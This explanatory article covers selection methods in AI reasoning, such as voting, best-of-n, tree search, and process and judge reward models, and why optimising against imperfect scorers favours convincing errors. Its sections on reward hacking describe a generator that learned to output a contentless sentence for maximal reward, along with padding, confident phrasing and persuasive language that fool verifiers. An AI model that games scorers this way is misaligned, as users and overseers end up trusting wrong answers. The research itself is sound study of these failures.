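# Persuasive errors in search-based AI reasoning: how selection favours them and why they are hard to inspect

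## How AI systems search over lines of reasoning and choose one

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word fragment (a token) after another. In search-based reasoning, a system uses the model to write several solutions, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. This is often more accurate than writing a single solution. Much of the early work used school mathematics, and commercial products now use versions of the method. Its weakness is that the system cannot observe correctness directly and has to rely on the score instead, so it can return a wrong solution that looks right.

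These systems search over chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a large enough model will produce such steps if its prompt contains a few worked examples. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the technique raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, reported that the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter model fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to give only the answer. Newer models write long chains without examples in the prompt because developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

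### One problem, four procedures

In a short problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The question is how much Jeff gets. Five equal shares of the money are 20 dollars each, and Jeff gets four of them, or 80 dollars.

The simplest procedure takes a single sample. When the researchers did this with a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the model correctly set up the equation 5x = 100, but then wrote x = 25 and answered 100. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and they had set it to zero, so asking again would in principle produce the same mistake. At a higher temperature the solutions vary, and each solution, including both the reasoning and the answer, is a candidate. Suppose the system samples four. Candidates A, B and C below are condensed from solutions in the paper; candidate D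 and all the scores are invented.

| Candidate | Reasoning | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brad gets x, Jeff 4x; 5x = 100; x = 20; 4 × 20 = 80 | 80 | 0.90 |
| B | Brad gets x, Jeff 4x; 5x = 100; x = 25; 4 × 25 = 100 | 100 | 0.70 |
| C | Brad gets 100, so Jeff gets 4 × 100 | 400 | 0.05 |
| D | Four fives are 20; 100 − 20 = 80 | 80 | 0.40 |

Majority voting counts final answers and ignores the scores. It returns the answer $a$ that maximises $\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$. Here that is 80, which gets two votes, while 100 and 400 get one each. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as self-consistency. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works when right answers agree and wrong ones differ. *The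 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the correct answer can win even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its errors are spread over many different answers.

A model's errors do not always spread across different answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draw 200 solutions to one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The wrong answer 1 came up 124 times and the right answer, 601, came up once. More samples would not have corrected the result, because voting selects the answer the model gives most often. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, as numbers can but proofs and business plans hardly ever do. And voting counts only final answers, not the reasoning behind them, so candidate D, whose arithmetic has nothing to do with the question, carries as much weight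 as candidate A.

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates independently and returns the one with the highest score, $\arg\max_{i \le n} v(y_i)$, where $v(y)$ is the score of candidate $y$. With the scores in the table, it returns candidate A. But if the scorer gave candidate B 0.93 despite its arithmetic error (100 divided by 5 is not 25), best-of-4 would return 100, while the vote would still return 80. Weighted voting, a hybrid of the two methods, adds up the scores behind each answer. It would also return 80 in this case, because the scores for 80 total 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.30. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends plain voting as the more robust choice when the scorer is noisy.

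Cobbe and colleagues ran best-of-n on the Jeff and Brad problem with two scorers. The scorer with 175 billion parameters ranked a correct solution first, while the one with 6 billion chose a solution like candidate C, in which Brad keeps all 100 dollars and Jeff gets 400.

Tree search uses the scorer earlier, while the solution is still being built. The system works step by step, scoring the partial chains, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. On this problem the model might propose three openings, "Brad gets x and Jeff 4x", scored 0.95; "four fives are 20", scored 0.20; and "Brad gets 100", scored 0.05. Welleck (2025), in *Advanced Inference Strategies*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, gives one rule for dividing the search budget among them, in which opening $i$ receives a share proportional to $\exp(v_i/\tau)$, where $v_i$ is its score. With ten continuations to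 allocate and $\tau = 0.5$, the three openings get seven, two and one. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the search further, and at $\tau = 0.2$ all ten go to the first. The scoring repeats at the next step, where "x = 20" competes with "x = 25". A vote or a final ranking then chooses among the finished chains. Because the scorer acts at every step, a sound opening that it scores low may never be developed into a complete solution.

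### What the scorers learn from

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues, who call their scorer a verifier, trained a model on the GSM8K training problems, drew 100 solutions from it for each of the roughly 7,500 problems, and trained a second model to predict which solutions were correct. No person needed to read the roughly 750,000 solutions to label them, because a program can compare each final number with the answer key.

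The label "correct" usually records only that the final answer matched, so candidate D would go into the training data as a good solution, just as candidate A would. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and give some evidence that it matters. When they relabelled the same solutions with a stronger model that could catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning, the outcome reward model trained on the new labels was noticeably better at selecting solutions. A scorer trained on outcomes can still pick up something about reasoning. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' hand-picked examples, the verifier gives a low score to a solution with the right answer and a faulty explanation.

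Many tasks have no answer key. For these, developers often train a reward model on preference data, in which people say which of two outputs they like better. Such labels are a less direct measure of correctness than an answer key.

A process reward model scores each step. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and released 800,000 of these labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For training, they used the labels only up to the first wrong step. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores and treated the product as the probability that every step is right. If the four steps of candidate A get 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the product is about 0.89. If candidate B's third step, the bad division, gets 0.10 and its other steps score as in A, the product is about 0.09. Step scores are attractive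 because one bad step can lower the whole solution's score this much, provided the scorer notices the error.

Human step labels are expensive, so most later work looks for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the most common one, in which the model finishes a partial solution many times and the step is rated by how often the continuations reach the right answer. The step labels then depend on the answer key again. If most continuations of "four fives are 20" go on to subtract 20 from 100, the method labels that step good. *PRO-Step* (2026) instead uses a second language model to label the steps of systems that search documents before answering. In a check of 50 examples, the research team agreed with 84% of that model's step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists methods that take labels from formal verification software, which can check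 some steps exactly. Even then, the finished scorer is a trained predictor, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that it can be gamed much as an outcome reward model can.

A judge model is a general language model instructed to assess or compare outputs. It needs no labelled solutions of its own because it relies on its general training to recognise good reasoning. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini rewrite each candidate as a theorem with lemmas and a proof, scan it for errors and return a verdict. They averaged repeated verdicts to score each candidate, using 50 per candidate in their scaling experiments. When the leading candidates scored within five points of one another and gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs. On the AIME problem, the only correct solution scored 0.98 and the best-scoring wrong answer scored 0.76. Zhao and colleagues call the checking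 ability of leading models of the time "remarkably weak" without this kind of careful prompting.

### Generator, selector and inspector

The generator writes the candidates. The selector, which may be a reward model, a judge model or a person, scores them and so determines which one is chosen. The inspector then checks the chosen output for errors. This is usually the user, but it can also be a code reviewer, a referee or a monitoring program. The selector's score is a proxy score, used in place of correctness. A convincing error is a wrong candidate that a particular selector or inspector accepts as right, though another may not.

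One model or person can do two of the jobs. In the Gemini experiments, a single model was both generator and selector. Cobbe and colleagues separated the two to avoid overfitting, but only partially, since they started the verifier as a copy of the generator. Majority voting has no separate selector and simply takes the answer the generator produces most often. A person who reads three drafts and sends one is both selector and inspector. So is a judge model that picks an answer and later audits it, but its audit adds little because the model will probably miss the same errors again.

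Someone checking an AI system's answer can usually read its chain of thought. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published when the company made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning visible, lists easier checking of answers as one benefit. It also acknowledges that the written thoughts may not reflect what produced the answer.

### Selection in current products

The same Anthropic post describes how the company's researchers sampled many independent thought processes and chose among them by majority vote, by asking a second copy of Claude, or by using a learned scorer. With the scorer and computation equivalent to 256 samples, the model reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Anthropic did not offer the method in its product at the time.

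Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes a paid mode that generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering, so it can do more than select one of them. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, says that the next version explores several hypotheses in parallel. OpenAI sells a comparable setting called Pro. Its system card for GPT-5 describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as the ordinary thinking model with "parallel test time compute", meaning that it runs several computations side by side when it receives a question. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro in the same way. The phrase doesn't specify how the system selects an answer. OpenAI treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for the Pro setting, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could change the risk. GPT-6 Astra Pro followed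 on September 4, 2026, according to the model marketplace OpenRouter, and may work similarly, judging by its name.

The same methods apply to coding. An agent that writes several patches (proposed changes to a program) and submits one is doing best-of-n over patches, but unlike with word problems, it can test its answers by running the code. Zheng and colleagues describe CodePRM, a system that learns to score steps partly from the results of running programs, then uses those scores to find and repair faulty steps before the code is finished. Tests still cover only what somebody thought to test, and when several patches pass, the agent still uses a score to choose among them.

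Proofs and research ideas are harder to judge. *LeanPRM* trains a scorer for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, using step labels grounded in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. New research ideas have no such backing, so when a system ranks them, the selector has little to go on except how promising each one looks. Mathematicians already use these modes to review work too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that Lisa Carbone of Rutgers University had the model review a specialised paper.

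The user sees little of the rejected candidates. On its help page for Deep Think, Google describes a wait of perhaps a few minutes, then a notice that a single response is ready, and its launch post does not mention showing the rejected ideas. This makes the answer harder to check, because disagreement among candidates is a warning sign and the user cannot see it. Someone who received only the correct AIME solution would not know that 199 other attempts had missed it, and someone who received only candidate B would not know that two of the other three attempts had answered 80.

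Choosing the line of reasoning with the highest score works only if the score tracks correctness. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that the accuracy of their smaller system rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. When the score doesn't match correctness, the search can choose reasoning that scores well but is wrong, and a person then has to find the error.

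## What makes an output persuasive rather than correct, and what selectors reward

The persuasiveness of an output $y$ to a checker $c$ is the probability $a_c(y)$ that the checker accepts it. The checker can be a selector or an inspector. Let $t(y)$ be 1 if the output is correct by the task's standard and 0 if it is wrong. Correct outputs can be persuasive too, and with a good checker most persuasive outputs are correct. A convincing error is an output with $t(y) = 0$ that the checker accepts.

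Best-of-n sampling accepts the top-ranked candidate, so whether a candidate is accepted depends on the others. In the AIME example above, a wrong solution would have been selected if the generator had not happened to write the only correct one.

An error can be persuasive without any intention to deceive. GPT-3 made an ordinary slip when it went from 5x = 100 to x = 25, but the solution is still persuasive to a scorer that overlooks the slip.

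Lies and sycophancy both overlap with convincing errors. A liar believes a statement is false and wants the listener to believe it. A convincing error can occur without that belief or intention, and a lie that fools nobody is not a convincing error. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a model's habit of agreeing with users instead of giving accurate information. The result can be a convincing error for a user who already holds the mistaken view, while a reader without that view may reject it at once.

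Reward hacking happens during training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, use the term for a model exploiting patterns that earn it undeserved high rewards. A model that learns to do this may produce many errors that are convincing, at least to that reward system. But a single sample from a model never trained against the scorer can also contain a convincing error.

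Reasoning is unfaithful when the written steps do not reflect what produced the answer. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models reached correct answers without following the steps they had written. Such steps can still form a valid argument, in which case a checker is right to accept them. A model can also faithfully write down the miscalculation that led to its wrong answer.

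### Four test cases

Some solutions reach the right answer by invalid steps. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, measured how often this happened with Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on yes/no questions that require combining several facts. The model gave the right answer in 59% of its solutions. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' on 100 samples (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

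That 19% is not a reliable estimate for other settings, because the model is old and guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right. Numerical answers are much harder to guess. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) cites a manual check of 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B gave to GSM8K problems, in which over 90% of the reasoning chains were valid.

Whether such a solution counts as an error depends on the task. If the user wants only the answer, $t(y) = 1$ and there is no error. If the user also needs the reasoning, as with a proof, then $t(y) = 0$, and the solution is a convincing error for any checker that looks only at final answers. Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether selectors get this weakness from their training labels. They gave verifiers five candidates per question: one sound solution, two with the right answer but bad reasoning, and two with the wrong answer.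 A verifier trained in the usual way, on answer labels, picked the sound solution 30% of the time, against 20% by chance. A verifier trained on solutions that a model had selected for their reasoning picked it 39% of the time. In a related experiment, they replaced more and more of the training examples with ones whose reasoning GPT-4 had approved. The verifier got better at picking sound solutions, but its answer accuracy hardly changed.

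A lucky guess is a more extreme case, because the steps have no bearing on the answer. Yona and colleagues inspected ten solutions to competition problems in which Pythia-12B, an older open model, had given the right answer. The reasoning was wrong in nine of them. One problem has two cyclists riding towards each other and asks how far the second has gone when they meet. The model multiplies 2 by 5 for no stated reason, writes 10 = 4x and concludes that x = 5. The correct answer happens to be 5 miles. A program that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, but a reader who checks the algebra would see that 10 = 4x gives x = 2.5. Repeated guessing can solve many such problems. The researchers found that a list of the 1,000 most common answers in the training set, made without looking at the test questions, contained the right answer for 73% of them.

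Conversely, a correct proof that looks clumsy has $t(y) = 1$, but $a_c(y)$ may be low, and rejecting it can lead to a polished wrong proof being selected instead. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in simple rule-based programs that compare answers with a key. Over 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers because of how they were written. For instance, a program may not recognise "180 minutes" as "3 hours". Judge models can also be too strict with proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model judge 204 competition proofs that already had human verdicts. Under strict instructions, it rejected 13% of the correct ones.

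In the same experiment, some errors convinced one checker and not another. With more lenient instructions, the model accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct, compared with 58% under the strict instructions. That works out to about seven times as many wrong proofs accepted under the lenient prompt. Since the model and the proofs were the same, the definition has to treat the prompt as part of the checker.

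### What process reward models respond to

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether changes in style can fool process reward models. They used two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The Skywork model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used its score at the last step. The Qwen model is meant to identify the first error, so they used its lowest step score. They had GPT-4o edit thousands of solutions or the questions attached to them, checked the edits, and recorded how much the score changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The score should stay the same when an edit preserves the meaning and fall sharply when it breaks the logic.

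| Edit | Mean change, Qwen | Mean change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Attach an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first three rows are encouraging. Wording and length had little effect on these two reward models' scores, whereas earlier reward models often scored longer answers higher. The Qwen model also resisted the researchers' direct search for inputs that would raise its scores on flawed solutions.

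The remaining rows are less reassuring. Tiwari and colleagues describe the two models as having opposite blind spots. When an unrelated question was attached, the drops in Skywork's scores clustered around 0.8, while many of Qwen's scores did not change. When the reasoning contained an invented assumption, Qwen's score often fell by a full point, although many corrupted solutions kept their scores, and Skywork's scores fell less overall. The averages support only half of this description. Qwen's average drop is far larger than Skywork's for invented assumptions, but it is also larger for unrelated questions. Averages can mislead here, because a solution that started at 0.1 cannot lose 0.8. Still, both models left many corrupted solutions with high scores, and Qwen's scores barely changed when there was no question.

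Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". That claim is stronger than these results support. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average. The rewording test doesn't show whether the models give clumsy prose lower scores, because GPT-4o's rewordings are presumably as fluent as the originals. Testing that would require clumsy but correct solutions. It would be fairer to say that the models check some things well and miss others, and that what they miss differs from model to model.

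The same researchers then looked at what happens when something exploits those gaps. They trained a small generator on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With a smaller Skywork model as the scorer, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, by which point the generator was answering every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematics, so a scorer that checks for the first wrong step has no error to penalise, though any person would see that it isn't a solution. The generator was too weak to solve many of these problems even before training, so the experiment is better evidence that scores can rise without accuracy rising than that training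 destroyed an existing skill.

To find out what the Skywork model had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained generator's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained generator had scored 0.246, so training had added 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The remaining 57% may not reflect better mathematics, since a wrong argument can also keep its score after rewording.

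This drop seems inconsistent with the table, where rephrasing lowered Skywork's figure by only 0.02. The training experiment used a smaller version of the scorer, which may be part of the reason. Training had also pushed the generator towards wording that received high scores from that scorer. A scorer that is steady on ordinary solutions can be unsteady on solutions optimised to score highly, and choosing the best of many candidates is a milder form of the same optimisation. A checker's accuracy on ordinary answers also doesn't predict how well it will resist this optimisation. Huang and colleagues found that some verifiers they had fine-tuned or taken from other developers were more accurate than general models in ordinary tests, but easier to exploit in training.

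### Padding and confident phrases

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that five process reward models gave solutions before and after edits that should leave both the answer and the logic intact. A higher score after such an edit would not reflect a better solution. The team collected model-written solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, planted subtle errors in half of them, and kept 4,687 solutions after filtering.

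Starting each step with a phrase such as "Clearly" or "By a well-known result" had a modest effect, raising the score by more than a tenth in 2.8% to 13.9% of solutions, depending on the model. Adding steps that only restated earlier ones had a larger effect, raising the score by that much in 1.9% to 47.6% of solutions, with the highest figure for the Qwen model. The lowest figures came from a model whose scores barely tracked correctness even before these changes, so they don't show that it is robust.

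How can padding help so much with a model that ignored length in the other study? Much of the answer probably lies in how the researchers combined the step scores. Shihab and colleagues averaged them. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ restatements with average score $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the overall score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r),$$

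assuming the original steps keep their scores. Restating something true is safe, so restatements may score well and pull up the average of a solution that contains a mistake.

For example, candidate B's steps in the Jeff and Brad problem scored 0.95, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.99, where 0.10 is the bad division. The average is about 0.75. Adding two restatements that score 0.98 each raises the average to about 0.83, a gain of roughly 10%, although the division is still wrong. Under the rule that Tiwari and colleagues used for the Qwen model, the score is the lowest step score, which stays at 0.10. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gives the padded version a slightly lower score. The studies also differ in that one made existing steps wordier and the other added new steps. Together, they suggest that a system's preference for length can come from the rule for combining scores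 as much as from the trained model.

These percentages don't measure how often errors became convincing, because the edits were made to both correct and wrong solutions, and even a score that goes from 0.050 to 0.056 counts as a rise of more than a tenth. For selection, the more useful measure is how well the scores still separate correct solutions from wrong ones. The correlation between the Qwen model's scores and correctness started at 0.434. Padding lowered it by 0.089 and confident phrases by 0.015. For a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters, prompted to act as a critic, the correlation fell by 0.010 with padding and 0.006 with confident phrases.

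### Confidence scores and broken reasoning

Some systems have no separate scorer and choose the candidate to which the generator assigns the highest probability. A simple version averages the log-probability of each token given the question and the preceding tokens. If this average measured the quality of reasoning, breaking the links between steps should make it much worse at picking correct solutions.

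Kim and Kim tested that with three small open models, five sets of mathematics and logic questions, and ten candidates per question. They broke the links in several ways, for instance by shuffling the sentences of each solution or by hiding all earlier steps while the model scored the current one. They damaged only the text used for scoring, so each candidate kept its original answer. They then checked whether the resulting scores still picked out the correct candidates.

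Kim and Kim report that shuffling or hiding reasoning steps lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Their published figures are inconsistent, but the loss is small in all of them. In the full results for shuffling, the average loss across three confidence measures is about 1.2 points, with Llama losing 2.1 and Qwen 0.3. In the main results for hidden steps, average losses range from 0.2 to 2.3 points. On one set of competition problems, scoring only an opening portion of each solution also worked about as well as scoring the whole.

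Kim and Kim take this as evidence that confidence mostly reflects local fluency and familiarity to the model. That is plausible, since a shuffled solution still consists of well-formed sentences. But a small loss is weak evidence if selecting by confidence was barely better than picking at random. Even if confidence doesn't depend on the logic, it can still be useful, because a model may write more fluently on familiar problems, where it is also more likely to be right. Confidence can mislead when the familiar approach to a problem is wrong, because the solution can then be both fluent and false.

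### What judge models reward

A judge model reads the whole solution and can write out its own criticism, so it has a better chance of following the argument. Wording can still affect its scores. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 judge models on mathematics solutions with added persuasive language that made them no more correct. All 14 were susceptible, and often gave inflated scores to incorrect solutions. The effect persisted when a judge compared two solutions side by side. This is a stronger result than the one for phrases like "Clearly", perhaps because the researchers used deliberate persuasion techniques rather than just confident-sounding openings.

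For proofs, the evidence that judges reward style is more indirect. Mahdavi and colleagues trained their Qwen judge on about 3,000 proofs with human verdicts. On the separate set of 204 competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They also gave the judge solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half the solutions were right, so accepting at random would give 50%. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer went from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. The judge had become much stricter, accepting 17% of the right-answer solutions instead of 67%, but it was hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

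They infer that the judge had learned to spot stylistic or procedural faults, such as a missing justification, and had not become much better at following the mathematics. They did not test this directly, for example by changing a proof's style but not its content. Alternatively, skill at judging proofs may not carry over well to problems with numerical answers.

The same paper helps explain why a judge might learn to rely on style. The researchers wrote a crude rule that marks a proof wrong if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise marks it right only if it contains a row of dashes. On the benchmark's test proofs, the rule was 65% accurate, ahead of GPT-4.1. The models represented in the benchmark often got geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with dashes. In such data, dashes are correlated with correct proofs,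 so a judge that learns to favour them will look accurate but can be misled by a wrong proof with the same formatting.

A capable judge can also miss serious errors in a weaker model's work. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, check 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Every proof contained a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Taking a majority vote over five judgements did not fix the problem, nor did giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison.

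## Why more candidates can produce more convincing errors

A selector that is rarely fooled can still choose badly when it has many candidates to compare, because a single convincing error is enough to win. Suppose a generator gives a correct answer 30% of the time, an ordinary error 68% of the time and a convincing error 2% of the time. The selector scores every convincing error above every correct answer, and every correct answer above every ordinary error. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer if the n candidates include at least one correct answer and no convincing error. The chance of drawing no convincing error is $0.98^n$. That includes the cases where all n candidates are ordinary errors, which have probability $0.68^n$, so

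$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.98^n - 0.68^n.$$

| n | Correct | Ordinary error | Convincing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 68.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 70.9% | 21.4% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 80.5% | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

Accuracy peaks at n = 8. Up to that point, extra candidates help mainly because the first few may all be ordinary errors. Beyond it, almost every set already contains a correct answer, so extra candidates mostly add chances to draw a convincing error. At n = 100 the selector returns a wrong answer in most cases, even though it does well on an ordinary test, ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one 97% of the time.

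Suppose convincing errors score the same as correct answers, and the system breaks ties at random. If the set contains at least one candidate of either kind, the winner is correct with probability 0.30/0.32. Accuracy is therefore $0.9375\,(1 - 0.68^n)$, which is 30% at n = 1, 89% at n = 8 and close to 94% at n = 100. It never falls as n grows, even though the generator makes convincing errors at the same rate as before. Accuracy fell in the first version because convincing errors outscored correct answers. When they only tie, they limit the gain from more candidates but don't reverse it.

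In a third version, one correct answer in a hundred is so clear that it outscores even the convincing errors. Accuracy is about 81% with 8 candidates, 36% with 100 and 95% with 1,000. With enough candidates, the result depends only on which kind of answer can score highest.

### The winner's curse

More generally, a candidate's score can be modelled as $v = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the selector's error. Even if the errors average zero and are independent of quality and of each other, the winner's error is positive on average. A candidate wins only if its error is large enough to lift its score above all the others, and the errors above any cutoff have a higher average than the errors as a whole.

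This is the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to an auction in which every bidder estimates an item's value. The highest bidder tends to be someone who estimated too high and therefore overpays.

The curse does not by itself make selection harmful. Suppose quality and error both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's score then averages 2.5 with 16 candidates and about 3.5 with 100, and in both cases half of it is quality and half is error. As the number of candidates grows, the score overstates the winner's quality by more, but that quality also rises.

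The harmful case is usually called Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The better-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper distinguishes a weak form, in which further selection on the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In the paper's example with normal distributions, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly.

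### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The form that applies depends partly on how often very large errors occur. Let $\bar F(s)$ be the chance that the error exceeds $s$. The error is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(s)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $s$ grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution.

The effect is easiest to see when quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with 30% of candidates correct. A correct answer scores above $s$ if its error exceeds $s-1$, while a wrong answer needs an error above $s$. Among candidates that score above $s$, the share of correct ones is

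$$\frac{0.3\,\bar F(s-1)}{0.3\,\bar F(s-1) + 0.7\,\bar F(s)}.$$

The formula also applies to best-of-$n$. If the runner-up scores $s$, the winner is a random draw from the outputs that score above $s$. The runner-up's score rises with $n$.

To reach the same score, a wrong answer needs an error one point larger than a correct answer does. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, a correct answer is about 17 times as likely as a wrong one to score above 3, and 110 times as likely to score above 5. The correct share is 88% above 3 and 98% above 5, and it approaches 100% as the threshold rises. With exponentially distributed errors, the ratio stays constant, so the correct share levels off, at 76% if the errors average one half. With a power law, $\bar F(s) = s^{-2}$ for $s \ge 1$, the correct share is 63% above a score of 2, 49% above 3 and 34% above 11, and it falls back towards 30%. When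 errors are heavy-tailed, needing one more point makes little difference to the probability if the required error is already large.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Their theorem assumes that error and quality are independent and that average quality is finite. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means roughly that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. For large $s$, the probability that quality exceeds $s$ must also be smaller than $\bar F(s)$, the probability that error exceeds $s$, by more than a factor of $s^p$ for some $p > 1$. Then, as the required score rises without limit, the average quality of the candidates that reach it approaches the generator's average, so selection eventually gives no improvement. If the error is still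 independent of quality but so light-tailed that $\bar F(s+1)/\bar F(s)$ goes to zero as $s$ grows, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a similar pattern when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, average quality rises and then stays level. With power-law errors, it rises and then drops sharply, back to where it started, and near the top a higher score can indicate lower quality. In one of their cases, the density of the error falls as $x^{-3.5}$. Among candidates that score above 2, those of quality 1 have an average score of 2.67, while those of quality 0 average 3.33. The poor candidates need larger errors to score above 2, and power-law errors that pass a higher threshold exceed it by more on average.

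El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this model to derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. Even if score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, selecting from less than about the top 14%, roughly the best of 7, may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume power-law errors and would be far too pessimistic for normally distributed ones.

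### When errors depend on quality

The independence assumption matters at least as much as the tails. In the three-type example, scores take only three values, so there are no heavy tails. Accuracy still collapses because the large positive errors occur on wrong answers.

Kwa and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The score is exact except for middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, almost all very high scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, which outscore much better answers. The paper says that average quality approaches 0 as scores rise. It actually approaches 1, because middling answers with quality near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high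 score, but the paper's conclusion that average quality no longer grows without bound still holds.

Other kinds of dependence between error and quality are worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has a heavier tail for worse answers. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet the average quality of the top scorers falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a different dependence, with exponentially distributed quality and power-law errors. It finds that quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

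In current selectors, errors that depend on quality seem a more plausible cause of trouble than heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Earlier experiments had found overoptimization with small reward models, so Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors probably depend on quality. Scorers whose output always lies between 0 and 1, like many process reward models, can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense.

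### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

We can calculate exactly how strongly best-of-n selection favours high-scoring outputs. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's samples that score lower than a given output. If no two outputs tie, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample, and its density for the best of n samples is $n u^{n-1}$. Compared with drawing a single sample, choosing the best of 16 therefore makes an output at the very top 16 times as likely and an output at the median about 1/2,000 as likely.

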